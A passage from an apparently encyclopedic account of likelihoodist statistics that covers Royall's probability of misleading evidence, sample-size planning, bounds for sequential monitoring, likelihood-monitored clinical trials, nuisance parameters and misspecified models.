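Conventional planning requires fewer observations. Rohde calculates that a 5% test with 80% power needs 25, which leaves the investigator a 0.34 chance of failing to obtain strong evidence for the alternative when it is true. Raising the power to 90% takes 35 observations and still leaves a chance of 0.22. The smaller samples suffice for a test partly because a test always leads to a decision, even when the likelihood ratio is near 1. With 55 observations, the 5% test would reject the null at an average of 0.222, where the data favour the null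 by about 2 to 1. Under Royall's plan, an average of 0.326 or more is strong evidence for 0.5, an average of 0.174 or less is strong evidence for 0, and an average between these values is weak evidence.

The required sample size depends much more on the distance between the means than on the threshold k. Raising k from 8 to 32 increases the number of observations needed for a 0.90 chance of strong evidence from 55 to 71, and lowers the probability of misleading evidence to 0.002. With k = 8, halving the distance to 0.25 roughly quadruples the required sample, from 55 to 218.

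Rohde points out that the two hypotheses need not have the same threshold either. An investigator who wants to be especially careful about announcing an effect could require a ratio of 32 for 0.5 but only 8 for 0. With 55 observations, this would lower the chance of misleading evidence for an effect from 0.008 to 0.003, but it would also lower the chance of strong evidence if the effect is real from 0.90 to 0.82.

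These probabilities hold only if one of the two means is the true one. If the true mean is 0.25, the study has a 0.29 chance of giving strong evidence for 0.5, the same chance for 0, and a 0.42 chance of giving weak evidence. The likelihood ratio still correctly compares how well 0 and 0.5 predicted the data, but the 0.008 probability does not guarantee that the favoured value is close to the true mean.

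The plan also satisfies Birnbaum's confidence concept for a design that meets its assumptions. Rohde claims only that this is possible in certain cases, with enough observations.

### The likelihood ratio after the study

If the 55 observations average 0.40, the likelihood ratio is 62 in favour of a mean of 0.5. If they average 0.33, it is 9. The design's probability of misleading evidence is 0.008 in both cases, so it does not reflect how much stronger the evidence is in the first.

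If an investigator uses the observed ratio as the threshold to make the probability of misleading evidence fit the result, that probability becomes the ordinary one-sided p-value. The ratio is at least 62 exactly when the average is at least 0.40, which has probability 0.0015 under the null. An investigator who reported 0.0015 as the probability that the evidence is misleading would be misreading the p-value and bringing back the measure that Royall wanted to replace.

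Royall's position implies that a likelihood ratio of 8 is equally strong evidence whether it comes from 5 observations or 55. It certainly changes the odds by the same factor. If the null is true in half of all studies, it is true in one in nine of those with a ratio of 8 in favour of 0.5, at either sample size.

Sample size does matter to a reader who learns only that a study found "strong evidence" at k = 8. About one such report in 13 is misleading with 5 observations, compared with about one in 116 with 55, because the larger study often produces likelihood ratios far above 8.

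*A power fallacy* makes a similar case against judging results by a study's power. In the example with means of 0 and 0.5, a 5% test on 100 observations has a power of 99.96%, but an average of 0.25 would give a likelihood ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way. A test on 10 observations has a power of only 47%, but an average of 1.0 would give a ratio of 43. Anyone would prefer the larger study before seeing the data, but the smaller one could turn out to be more informative.

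### Reception of the 2000 paper

The Toronto statistician Michael Evans and James Berger's co-author Wolpert (2000, *Comment*) contributed to the discussion that the journal printed with Royall's paper.

Strug, Rohde and Corey (2007) took up the planning method in *An Introduction to Evidential Sample Size Calculations*, working out sample-size formulas for several basic models. Geneticists and particle physicists adopted the vocabulary of misleading evidence.

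Evans returned to Royall's theory in *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* (2024) and wrote that repeated sampling plays no role in its account of evidence. His difficulty with the theory arises when an investigator cares about only one part of the parameter, as is often the case. The theory starts from a likelihood proportional to the probability of the observed data, and Evans sees no general way to define a likelihood for that part alone that keeps this connection with probability. The plan for 55 observations avoids the problem by treating the standard deviation as known. When it is unknown, a mean of 0.5 no longer gives the data a definite probability, and the investigator must decide how to handle the standard deviation before forming the ratio on which the plan depends.

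## Looking after every observation: calculations since 1999

Royall's formula for the probability of misleading evidence assumes a single look at the data. When Royall presented his approach at the International Statistical Institute in 1999, the Danish statistician Steffen Lauritzen asked about a scientist who keeps looking. In *Discussion of Papers on the Foundation of Statistical Science*, he compared two experiments in which measurements of an unknown mean μ have a standard deviation of 1. In the first, the scientist plans 100 measurements, and they average 1.1. In the second, the scientist keeps measuring until the sample mean is more than 10 standard errors from zero, which happens at the hundredth measurement, again with an average of 1.1.

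The two likelihood functions are identical. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the second experiment will eventually end even if μ is zero, so the experimenter is certain to obtain what looks like overwhelming evidence against a true hypothesis. Armitage had raised the same problem with Savage forty years earlier.

Lauritzen thought most statisticians would distrust the second result, and he called the person who produced it a "manipulating scientist". He found Royall's way of planning studies illuminating, but he pointed out that the probability of misleading evidence seemed to be 1 in this case, although Royall had said it has a small upper bound. He asked whether there was "any other way than calling his cards". Royall does not seem to have published a reply.

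### Why the limit still holds

The limit of 1/k applies to a rival value named before the data come in. Suppose the scientist had named 1.1. At the hundredth measurement, the likelihood ratio for 1.1 over 0 would be

$$\exp\left[100\left(1.1 \times 1.1 - \frac{1.1^2}{2}\right)\right] = e^{60.5} \approx 2 \times 10^{26}.$$

If μ is zero, the probability of ever reaching a ratio that large is at most 1 in 2 × 10²⁶, whatever the stopping rule. The manipulating scientist can be certain of success only by choosing the rival value after seeing the data and setting it equal to the observed mean. If the experiment stops after a million measurements, that mean is only about 0.01, and the same data favour 0 over 1.1 by a factor with more than 250,000 digits.

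Lauritzen also wanted a formal way to distinguish manipulative designs from harmless ones, such as a study in which some patients leave before the outcome is known. Neither kind of design changes the likelihood function. He suggested treating the scientist as a third player in the game between nature and the statistician. A likelihoodist needs the distinction when the rival hypothesis is chosen from the data, but not when comparing two simple hypotheses stated in advance.

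Another likelihoodist reply is to deny that the two experiments have the same likelihood function. Lindsey, in *Stopping rules and the likelihood function*, argued that a valid likelihood function must contain at least the information needed to carry out the experiment. Lauritzen's second scientist had to know the running mean after every measurement, while the first needed only to count to 100. On Lindsey's view, designs that lead to the same reported likelihood can therefore have different underlying likelihood functions. The likelihood ratio for any two fixed means is still the same in both experiments, and for 1.1 over 0 it is e^60.5.

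### The tepee function

For a rival fixed in advance, the remaining question is how close the probability of ever being misled comes to 1/k. Jeffrey Blume answered it in a 2008 paper on sequential trials, which *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* describes as the counterpart of Royall's 2000 analysis. Let Δ be the distance between the two means in standard deviations of a single measurement. Blume and Choi give Blume's result for an investigator who looks after every observation without limit:

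$$P_0(\text{ratio ever reaches } k) \approx \frac{e^{-\rho\Delta}}{k}.$$

Blume named this the tepee function. Its plot against the rival mean rises to a sharp peak next to the true mean and slopes down on both sides.

The constant ρ corrects for overshoot, which keeps the probability below 1/k. With normal data, the running total of the measurements passes its boundary by an average of about 0.583 standard deviations. This adds 0.583Δ to the logarithm of the ratio. The study therefore behaves like a continuous one with a higher threshold of

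$$k\,e^{0.583\Delta}.$$

For k = 8 and Δ = 0.5, the higher threshold is 10.7, and the probability of misleading evidence with unlimited looks is 1/10.7, or 0.093. This is about four and a half times the maximum for a single look at the data, 0.021. For k = 32 and the same Δ, the tepee function gives 0.023.

| Distance Δ | Probability of ever misleading at k = 8 | Average number of observations when it misleads |
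|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.118 | 430 |
| 0.25 | 0.108 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 0.093 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 5 |

The last column follows from the proof of the 1/k limit. Every sequence that reaches the threshold is roughly k times as probable under the rival hypothesis as under the true one. The misleading sequences are therefore much like those we would see if the rival hypothesis were true, and they take about as long to reach k.

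Data examined only once hardly ever give misleading evidence for a false hypothesis very close to the truth. With unlimited checking, misleading evidence is most likely for such a hypothesis, but it takes a long time to appear. At a distance of 0.1, which Rohde classes as a trivial effect, an investigator has almost a 12% chance of eventually finding a misleading likelihood ratio of 8. When this happens, it takes more than 400 observations on average.

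### Starting late and stopping at a maximum

Few investigators would stop a study after two or three observations, and none can continue forever. Blume's extended bump function covers looks after every observation from number m₀ to number m. With s = m₀ − 1 and b = (ln k)/Δ + ρ, it is

$$\begin{aligned}
&\Phi\left(-\frac{b}{\sqrt m}-\frac{\Delta\sqrt m}{2}\right)+\Phi\left(-\frac{b}{\sqrt s}-\frac{\Delta\sqrt s}{2}\right)\\
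&\quad+\frac{e^{-\rho\Delta}}{k}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt s}-\frac{\Delta\sqrt s}{2}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt m}-\frac{\Delta\sqrt m}{2}\right)\right].
\end{aligned}$$

The first term is roughly the chance that the ratio is above the threshold at the end, and the second is the chance that it is already above it when the looks begin. The third accounts for ratios that cross in between and fall back before the end. If the looks start at the first observation and never stop, only the tepee function remains.

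Royall's planning method called for 55 observations to compare means of 0 and 0.5 at k = 8. Monitoring the same study changes the probability of misleading evidence for 0.5 as follows.

| When the investigator looks | Probability of misleading evidence |
|---|---|
| Only after observation 55 | 0.008 |
| After every observation from 25 to 55 | 0.047 |
| After every observation from 10 to 55 | 0.080 |
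| After every observation from 1 to 55 | 0.089 |
| After every observation, without limit | 0.093 |

Monitoring from the tenth observation makes misleading evidence ten times as likely as it is with a single look at the end. Skipping the first nine looks barely reduces the risk, because the likelihood ratio for this rival hypothesis usually takes more than nine observations to reach 8. The maximum of 55 observations barely reduces it either. Waiting until observation 25 cuts the risk by almost half but also removes much of the benefit of stopping early.

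That benefit can be large when the investigator is willing to stop for strong evidence in either direction. Blume and Choi adapt Wald's approximations to this design. With the same threshold k on both sides and no maximum sample size, the probability of misleading evidence becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + k\,e^{\rho\Delta}}.$$

For means of 0 and 0.5 and k = 8, the probability of misleading evidence is 0.085. The study reaches strong evidence for the true hypothesis with probability 0.915, after an average of 16 observations. Royall's fixed plan needed 55 observations for a similar chance of reaching strong evidence for the true hypothesis, but its probability of misleading evidence was only 0.008. To match that probability, the monitored study needs a threshold of about 93, which raises its average length to 38 observations. This is still almost a third fewer than the fixed plan needs, and the monitored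 study never ends with weak evidence, though some studies can run well past 55 observations.

### Rivals chosen from the data

Lauritzen's scientist uses the best-fitting mean as the rival, so the tepee function does not apply. Blume and Choi call the corresponding risk the probability of being led astray, meaning the chance of finding at least one false alternative that the data favour over the true null by a factor of k or more. For alternatives on one side of the null and looks after every observation from m₀ to m, they give the limit

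$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln k}}{2k\sqrt{\pi}}\,\ln\left(\frac{m}{m_0}\right).$$

The limit doubles if the investigator allows alternatives on both sides. Blume and Choi base the formula on a result in Lorden's *Open-ended tests for Koopman-Darmois families* (1973). Lorden had reached it by a heuristic argument and then verified it for a normal mean by treating the running total as a continuous process.

The logarithm appears because consecutive looks use mostly the same data. When the null is true, the sample mean after m observations, measured in standard errors, has a correlation of √(m₀/m) with its value after m₀ observations. This correlation depends only on the ratio of the sample sizes, so going from 10 observations to 20 gives the investigator as many new chances to find misleading evidence as going from 1,000 to 2,000. At k = 8, each doubling of the sample adds about 0.035 to the limit.

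| Maximum sample divided by sample at first look | k = 8 | k = 20 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single look) | 0.021 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.234 | 0.112 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 0.351 | 0.169 | 0.113 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.703 | 0.337 | 0.227 |

Blume and Choi's main example is a trial with a maximum of 500 participants. The investigators start looking at the data when 10% of them have enrolled, and they stop as soon as the data favour any beneficial effect over no effect by a factor of 20. They may look about 450 times, in effect choosing a new alternative each time, but their chance of obtaining misleading evidence is only 0.0562 according to the formula. If they had started looking at the fifth participant, the chance would be 0.112.

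The figures in the first row of the table are peaks of the bump function, Φ(−√(2 ln k)), because the logarithmic formula fails for a single look. When m equals m₀, ln(m/m₀) is zero, so the formula would give a single look no chance of producing misleading evidence. The formula adds up the chances of crossing the threshold after the first look but omits the chance that the likelihood ratio is already past it at that look. More looks can only increase the risk, so the formula cannot be a strict upper limit when its value is below the single-look figure. At k = 8, this happens when the maximum sample size is less than about one and a half times the sample size at the first look.

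The known error rates for repeated 5% tests provide a further check. A result 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, gives a likelihood ratio of 6.83 for the best-fitting mean over zero. For looks after the first and second observations, the doubled formula gives 0.079, slightly below the true 0.083. For a hundred looks, it gives 0.53, well above the true 0.375. Over long ranges the formula is too high mainly because it assumes continuous monitoring, and the ratio is less likely to be seen crossing the threshold when the investigator looks only after each observation. Blume and Choi's simulations fit this pattern. For k = 20 and a maximum of 100 events, they found a probability of about 0.071 when looks began with the first event, against a limit of 0.112. When looks began with the tenth, they found 0.051, against a limit of 0.056.

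An investigator can average over alternative hypotheses, using weights fixed beforehand, instead of choosing one from the data. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) proposes measures of evidence that generalise this idea.

### How long the manipulating scientist has to wait

Lauritzen's scientist is certain to succeed eventually, but success requires a sample mean 10 standard errors from zero. At that distance, the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting mean over a mean of zero is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The distance in the law of the iterated logarithm, √(2 ln ln n) standard errors, reaches 10 only when the sample size n has about 2 × 10²¹ digits.

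The formula for data-chosen rivals gives the chances before then. Counting both directions, the probability of success within m measurements is at most about

$$8 \times 10^{-22} \times \ln m.$$

A scientist who had taken a billion measurements every second since the Big Bang would have about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. If the true mean were zero, the chance that the sample mean had ever been 10 standard errors away from zero would be about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Raising that chance to one half would take so many measurements that writing out their number would require almost 3 × 10²⁰ digits.

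In the example, the scientist stops at the hundredth measurement. If μ is zero, the probability of seeing a mean that far out is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ at each look, so the probability of seeing one at least once in a hundred looks is at most a hundred times that. The result is excellent evidence against zero, even from someone determined to find such evidence. A reader who doubts it has more reason to suspect a faulty instrument or invented data than the stopping rule.

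Lauritzen's objection is much stronger at ordinary thresholds. The likelihood ratio for the best-fitting mean against zero reaches 8 when the sample mean is only 2.04 standard errors from zero. When the true mean is zero, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.47 on the chance of reaching that ratio in either direction over a hundredfold range of sample sizes. The exact error rates for repeated 5% tests suggest that the real figure is not far below 0.375. An investigator with a modest budget can therefore have a good chance of misleading a reader who accepts 8 as fairly strong evidence against zero. To keep the chance to 5% over a thousandfold range, the reader would have to require a ratio of about 180.

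Blume argued in 2002 that an evidential analysis needs only a graph of the whole likelihood function. Such a graph shows how tiny the effect is if a manipulator succeeded late. It helps less if the manipulator succeeded after 20 observations, when the best-fitting mean is almost half a standard deviation from zero and the graph is still wide.

### Trials monitored by likelihood ratios

Blume and Choi designed a likelihood-based trial of a chemotherapy drug in patients having surgery for pancreatic cancer. They compared a hazard ratio of 1, meaning the drug does not change the rate of recurrence, with one of 0.415, the benefit that earlier results suggested. The trial would stop as soon as the data favoured either value over the other by a factor of 20. With no maximum size, the trial would have a 0.037 probability of producing misleading evidence. It would need an average of 32 recurrences,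 and 95% of such trials would end within 75. If 80% of the patients had a recurrence during the study, 94 patients would provide 75 recurrences.

The sponsors had planned a Bayesian trial with at most 50 patients in each group. They would check the results after every recurrence from the tenth onwards and stop once the probability of any benefit passed 0.95. In Blume and Choi's simulations, this rule wrongly stopped 13.2% of trials of a useless drug, and 32.2% when the maximum was 1,000 patients per group. The likelihood design, with 50 patients per group and the same first look, produced misleading evidence for the drug in 3.2% of these trials. But when the drug was effective, the likelihood design found strong evidence for it in only 85.6% of trials, while the Bayesian rule correctly stopped 96%.

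The likelihood design misled less often partly because it compared no effect with one large, fixed effect, so the 1/k limit held. The Bayesian rule counted any benefit, however small, which gave a long trial of a useless drug many chances to produce a slightly favourable result. A Bayesian who compared the likelihood design's two values would stop at nearly the same point as that design.

Blume and Choi also show how to decide whether a trial is worth continuing. The final likelihood ratio is the ratio so far multiplied by the ratio from the remaining data. Suppose the ratio is 10 after 50 of 100 planned observations, and the investigators hope to reach 32. The remaining 50 must contribute a ratio of at least 3.2. The probability of this is 0.92 if the alternative, a mean of 0.5, is true and 0.018 if the null, a mean of 0, is true.

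Adams (2022), in *A Likelihoodist Trial Procedure Performs Well Under Simulation*, proposed a procedure that compares effects above and below the smallest one that would matter to patients. The trial has a minimum and a maximum sample size, and between them it stops if the likelihood ratio favors either side by more than 20. In a simulation of 1,000 trials, 59% stopped early with correct evidence and 0.4% with misleading evidence. Another 4.7% reached the maximum sample size with a ratio that favored the wrong side, but the average ratio in those trials was only 1.8, which Royall would class as weak evidence.

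The 0.4% figure depends on the effects Adams simulated, which were spread so widely that few were close to the dividing line. Adams's ratio is also larger than the usual one. The procedure stops at about 2.25 standard errors from the line, where the best-fitting effect is about 12.6 times as well supported as the effect on the line. If the true effect is exactly on the line, Blume and Choi's formula with k = 12.6 and a fourfold range of sample sizes gives about a 5% chance of stopping early in each direction.

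During the COVID-19 pandemic, American hospitals ran a large trial that used likelihood ratios to assess the evidence. In *Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)*, Self, Stewart and colleagues (2021) set out a plan to give 1,000 hospitalised adults either a placebo or plasma from people who had recovered from the disease. They wanted the trial's independent monitoring board to be able to look at the data at any time and change the sample size as the pandemic developed. A p-value requires investigators to define the rules for looking in advance, so they chose likelihood ratios and planned to accept a ratio of 7 or more as sufficient evidence of benefit.

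The board would examine the data after 150, 450 and 750 patients, and more often if it wished. The plan had no rule for stopping early for benefit, but the trial would stop for safety if the likelihood ratio for higher mortality with plasma passed 6.3 at the first look, 4.0 at the second or 3.3 at the third. Self and colleagues set these thresholds so that the trial would have a 10% chance of stopping if plasma had no effect on mortality. They also simulated the whole design and found that the chance of wrongly declaring a benefit was below 5%.

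Self and colleagues wrote that a likelihood ratio keeps its meaning and reliability regardless of the number of interim analyses. The claim about reliability is too strong for the ratios they used. They equate a likelihood ratio of 6.3 for mortality with a p-value of about 0.0275, which is correct only if the ratio compares the best-fitting difference with no difference. The rival hypothesis is therefore chosen from the data, so the 1/k limit does not apply. A ratio of 7 for the best-fitting effect corresponds to 1.97 standard errors, almost exactly the conventional 5% threshold. If the board had checked the data after every patient from the 150th to the 1,000th and declared a benefit at the first ratio of 7, the chance of a false finding could have been as high as about 0.11 under the formula. The trial avoided most of that risk because the board had only a few planned looks and no rule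 for declaring success early.

Among 960 patients, the odds ratio for a worse outcome with plasma was 1.04, with a 1/7 support interval from 0.82 to 1.33. The trial was designed to detect a benefit corresponding to an odds ratio of 0.73. Assuming a normal likelihood, the data favour no effect over that benefit by a factor of roughly 60. A non-significant p-value would not have shown the strength of this support.

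Checking the data after every patient is much rarer. Penn State's course notes, *Likelihood Methods*, explain that investigators very seldom use Wald's sequential test in clinical trials because outcomes often take a long time to observe. Cuffe, Ait-Khaled and colleagues (2010), in *Novel monitoring technique to minimise the risk for patients*, describe a study where it was practical because they could judge the response at day 11. They were testing a new HIV drug in patients whose virus resisted an older one. They asked the clinical team which response rates would be unacceptable, turned the answers into a likelihood-ratio threshold, and checked the data against it after every patient.

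| Patients observed | Failures that would stop the study | Failures needed under a fixed 70% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 16 | 7 | 12 |
| 20 | 8 | 14 |
| 30 | 10 | 21 |

Each failure adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and each success subtracts a fixed amount, so the boundary is close to a straight line, at about 2.6 failures plus 0.24 for every patient. The failure rate that would stop the study therefore falls from 100% after four patients to 33% after thirty. A fixed 70% rule would not take into account how much evidence had accumulated.

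The drug worked in 21 of 27 patients, but five of the six failures were among the nine whose virus was less susceptible to it. Five failures in nine crossed the boundary, and Cuffe and colleagues stopped enrolling patients with less susceptible virus. With only nine patients, the likelihood ratio could have been misleading by chance, but stopping by mistake would only have meant learning less about one group, while continuing by mistake would have given more patients a drug that was failing.

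## Nuisance parameters and wrong models, 2000 to the present

The 1/k limit and the bump function assume that each hypothesis gives the data a definite probability and that one of the two hypotheses is true. Most studies do not meet the first condition because their models contain unknown quantities besides the one of interest, and few scientists would claim that their models meet the second exactly. An investigator can still calculate a likelihood ratio in these cases, but it may mislead much more often.

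### Unknown parameters that are not of interest

Suppose an engineer records the wear on a machine part every hour. The readings follow a straight line plus normally distributed errors of known variance, and the engineer wants to know the slope. The starting level is a nuisance parameter. The engineer can't calculate the probability of the readings from a proposed slope without also specifying a starting level.

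There are two common ways to supply it. Write θ for the parameter of interest and η for the nuisance parameter. The profile likelihood uses the best-fitting η for each value of θ:

$$L_p(\theta) = \max_{\eta} L(\theta, \eta).$$

The estimated likelihood, which Breheny (2025), in *Profile likelihood*, calls the plug-in likelihood, uses the same value for every θ. This is η̂, the η that fits best when both parameters are free:

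$$L_e(\theta) = L(\theta, \hat\eta).$$

In his 2000 paper, Royall showed that the bump function describes profile likelihood ratios in large samples, as long as the number of nuisance parameters stays fixed. It does not describe estimated likelihood ratios, because they treat the nuisance parameters η as known and so overstate the evidence.

In the engineer's problem, a steeper line can fit the readings almost as well as the best line if it starts lower. The profile likelihood allows this adjustment. The estimated likelihood holds the starting level fixed, so a change of slope looks much worse than it is. Breheny gives the general formula for how sharply the log of the profile likelihood curves. With one nuisance parameter it is

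$$I_{11} - \frac{I_{12}^2}{I_{22}},$$

where I₁₁ is the information about θ when η is known, I₂₂ is the information about η when θ is known, and I₁₂ measures how far a change in one can make up for a change in the other. The estimated likelihood uses I₁₁ alone. For n hourly readings with a standard deviation of 1, I₁₁ is about n³/3 and the subtracted term is about n³/4, which leaves n³/12. The estimated likelihood therefore claims four times as much information as the engineer has, and its ratios are the fourth power of the profile ratios. A profile ratio of 1.7 becomes 8, and one of 8 becomes 4,096.

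At the distance between two slopes where misleading evidence is most likely, the probability of a misleading profile likelihood ratio of 8 is 0.021. For the estimated likelihood ratio it is 0.154, which exceeds the universal bound of 0.125, and a larger sample does not reduce it. The two methods agree in large samples when I₁₂ is zero, as it is for the mean and standard deviation of normal data.

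Royall's result for profile likelihoods is less reliable in small samples. For normal measurements with a known standard deviation, the chance that some mean on a chosen side of the true mean has at least 8 times its likelihood is 0.021. When the standard deviation is unknown and the profile likelihood is used, the chance is 0.115 for two measurements, 0.042 for five and 0.025 for twenty.

The result fails completely if the number of nuisance parameters grows with the data. In a problem named after Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott, a laboratory estimates the variance of its measurement error by measuring each of many specimens twice, where each specimen has its own unknown true value. The profile likelihood replaces each true value with the average of the two readings. The readings vary less around their average than around the true value, so the best-supported variance approaches half the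 true variance as specimens are added. If the true variance is 1, the profile likelihood ratio favouring 1/2 over 1 grows by a typical factor of 1.21 with each specimen. After 100 specimens, its typical value is in the hundreds of millions.

The laboratory can avoid this by using only the difference between the two readings, whose distribution does not depend on the specimen's true value. The differences have an ordinary likelihood, so the 1/k limit applies. Survival studies can take a similar approach with the partial likelihood, which David Cox introduced in the 1970s. Each time a participant has an event, such as a recurrence of cancer, the partial likelihood includes the probability that it happened to that participant and not to one of the others still at risk. The unknown background risk at that moment is the same for all of them, so it cancels. According to Blume and Choi, the 1/k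 limit also applies to these partial likelihoods.

Some problems have no such device, and for these likelihoodists usually fall back on the profile likelihood. *The Concept of Statistical Evidence* objects that this is inconsistent with a theory founded on likelihood, because a profile likelihood is often not the likelihood of any model. *Is profile likelihood a true likelihood?* (2018) replies that a marginal distribution is obtained by integrating a joint probability distribution over some of its variables, yet nobody denies that it is a probability distribution. This is a fair case for calling the profile likelihood a likelihood, but the 1/k limit still does not hold for maximised likelihoods.

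### When neither hypothesis is true

If both hypotheses are false, evidence can no longer be misleading in Royall's sense of favouring the false one. Dennis and colleagues therefore redefine misleading evidence as a ratio of at least k in favour of the hypothesis further from the truth. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If g gives the true probabilities and f those of a model, the divergence of f from g is

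$$K(g, f) = \sum_x g(x) \ln \frac{g(x)}{f(x)}.$$

This is the average amount, in natural logarithms, by which each observation favours the truth over the model. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. The log of the likelihood ratio for f₁ over f₀ changes by an average of

$$K(g, f_0) - K(g, f_1)$$

per observation, so in the long run the ratio favours whichever model is nearer.

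If a coin lands heads with probability 0.55, its divergence from a model with probability 0.50 is 0.005, compared with 0.021 for a model of 0.65 and 0.159 for one of 0.80. The log likelihood ratio for 0.80 against 0.50 therefore falls by an average of 0.154 per toss, favouring the nearer model, 0.50. The ratio for 0.65 against 0.50 also moves towards 0.50 on average, but by only 0.016 per toss.

This drift guarantees the right answer eventually. It does not guarantee that the ratio stays low on the way. As Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, state it, Ville's inequality applies to a process whose expected next value is never more than its present value. A head multiplies the ratio for 0.65 over 0.50 by 1.3 and a tail multiplies it by 0.7, so the expected factor per toss is

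$$0.55 \times 1.3 + 0.45 \times 0.7 = 1.03.$$

That is above 1, and the proof of the 1/k limit fails.

A weaker limit survives. Raising the ratio to a power h between 0 and 1 shrinks its large values, and for the right h the expected factor is exactly 1:

$$0.55 \times 1.3^h + 0.45 \times 0.7^h = 1.$$

The solution is h ≈ 0.345. The ratio reaches k exactly when its hth power reaches kʰ, so by Ville's inequality the probability of ever reaching k is at most 1/kʰ. For k = 20, the bound is 0.36, compared with 0.05 if the null were true. The same method works for 0.80 against 0.50.

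| | 0.80 against 0.50 | 0.65 against 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for a head | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Factor for a tail | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average change in the log ratio per toss | −0.154 | −0.016 |
| Expected factor per toss | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Power h | 0.69 | 0.345 |
| Limit on the chance of ever reaching 20 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The true chance is slightly below each limit because of overshoot. To bring the limit for 0.65 against 0.50 down to 0.05, the investigator would have to require a ratio of about 5,900. The limit also depends on which side of 0.50 the coin's true probability lies. If it were 0.45, h would be about 1.66 and the limit for a ratio of 20 would be 0.007.

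A likelihoodist can say that the trouble comes from leaving the true value out of the comparison. Suppose 185 tosses of a coin give 112 heads. These data favour 0.65 over 0.50 by a factor of 28, but they also favour the true value, 0.55, over 0.50 by a factor of 20. A graph of the whole likelihood function would show that 0.55 and 0.65 are almost equally well supported. This answer works well when the tosses are independent, because every possible true value is then a point on the graph. It doesn't help if the tosses influence one another, or if the model is wrong in some other way that no parameter value can represent.

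Looking only once does not restore the limit either. Let D be the absolute difference between the two divergences and σ the standard deviation of one observation's contribution to the log ratio. Dennis and colleagues use the central limit theorem to show that the probability of misleading evidence is highest after about (ln k)/D observations, where it is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{2\sqrt{D \ln k}}{\sigma}\right).$$

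If one of the hypotheses is true and the data are normal, this is the peak of the bump function. When the hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.65 or 0.50, but the true probability is 0.55, the peak for k = 20 is 0.076, reached at 185 tosses. This is already more than 1/20.

Dennis and colleagues consider a coin with a true probability of 0.65 and two models that put it at 0.75 and 0.50, of which 0.75 is slightly nearer. They compare likelihood ratios with a Neyman–Pearson test that takes 0.75 as the null and has a nominal error rate of 5%. The results below, for k = 8, are exact or nearly exact.

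| Tosses | Test rejects 0.75 in favour of 0.50 | Likelihood ratio of 8 or more for 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 0.999 | 0.14 |
| 2,000 | 1.000 | 0.03 |

Dennis and colleagues write that the test's result "should give pause to all science". That is too strong, because the coin's probability is not 0.75 and the test correctly rejects a false hypothesis. The mistake is to conclude that the probability must therefore be 0.50. They acknowledge that the problem goes away here if the investigator tests "0.75 or more" against "less than 0.75", though it can return if the data do not come from independent tosses. The right-hand column is just as important for a likelihoodist, because at 100 tosses the probability of misleading evidence is almost twice the universal bound.

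The worst case is when both models are equally far from the truth, as 0.75 and 0.50 are when the true probability is about 0.631. In a large sample, each model then has a probability close to one half of being strongly favoured, and an investigator who watches the ratio indefinitely is certain to see it pass any threshold in both directions. A reader who sees a ratio of 32 for 0.75 will not suspect a tie, though one could reasonably say that the result is not an error, since neither model is better.

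### Robust adjusted likelihoods

Royall and Tsou (2003), in *Interpreting statistical evidence by using imperfect models*, looked for conditions under which a wrong model still gives reliable evidence. They first distinguished the object of interest, which the investigator wants to learn about, from the object of inference, which is the parameter value that brings the working model closest to the truth. In a normal model for incomes, for example, the object of inference is the mean. If incomes are skewed and the investigator wants to know the median, the likelihood ratio will eventually favour the mean over the median by an arbitrarily large factor, so the investigator needs a different model.

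When the two objects coincide, the ratio heads for the right value but may exaggerate the evidence. Royall and Tsou correct this by raising it to a power:

$$\left(\frac{L(\theta_1)}{L(\theta_0)}\right)^{a/b}.$$

Here a is the average curvature that one observation adds to the log likelihood, and b is the variance of the slope it adds. If the model is right, the two are equal and the correction makes no difference in large samples. In practice the investigator estimates both from the data.

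Counts of parasites or accidents illustrate the correction. The usual model for counts, the Poisson distribution, assumes that the variance equals the mean. If the variance is twice the mean, b is twice a, and the corrected ratio is the square root of the original, so an apparent ratio of 64 becomes 8. The highest probability of a misleading ratio of 8 in a large sample is 0.075 without the correction and returns to 0.021 with it.

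*A robust adjustment of the profile likelihood* (Stafford, 1996) anticipated the idea by correcting the variance of profile likelihoods under mild errors in the model. Royall and Tsou's method also covers profile likelihoods. They proved that the adjusted likelihood never contains more information, on average, than the likelihood from a true model, and found important examples in which it contains just as much. *Statistical evidence for GLM regression parameters* (Blume, Su and colleagues, 2007) extended the method to regression, tested it on simulated data and on rates of parasitic infection among Philippine adolescents, and showed how to get the exponent used in the adjustment from standard software. The calculation is closely related to the "sandwich" standard errors that frequentists use for the same purpose.

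Geneticists have used the correction where the right likelihood is too hard to compute. *A composite likelihood ratio approach to the analysis of correlated binary data* examines whether a genetic variant affects the risk of a trait, such as reading disability, in large families. Relatives resemble one another, but the working model treats them as independent and multiplies their probabilities. If each family were a pair of siblings with identical genes and outcomes, this would count every observation twice and square the ratio. The correction would then raise the ratio to the power a/b = 1/2, undoing the squaring. The paper proves that the bump function describes the corrected ratios in large samples.

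The correction changes nothing for the coin with a true probability of 0.55. Its tosses are independent with a fixed probability, so a equals b and the power is 1. Royall and Tsou deal with a wrong family of distributions, and their guarantee concerns ratios that compare a false value with the best one. It does not cover the coin investigator, who has the right family but has compared two wrong values.

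### Evidence as an estimate of distance

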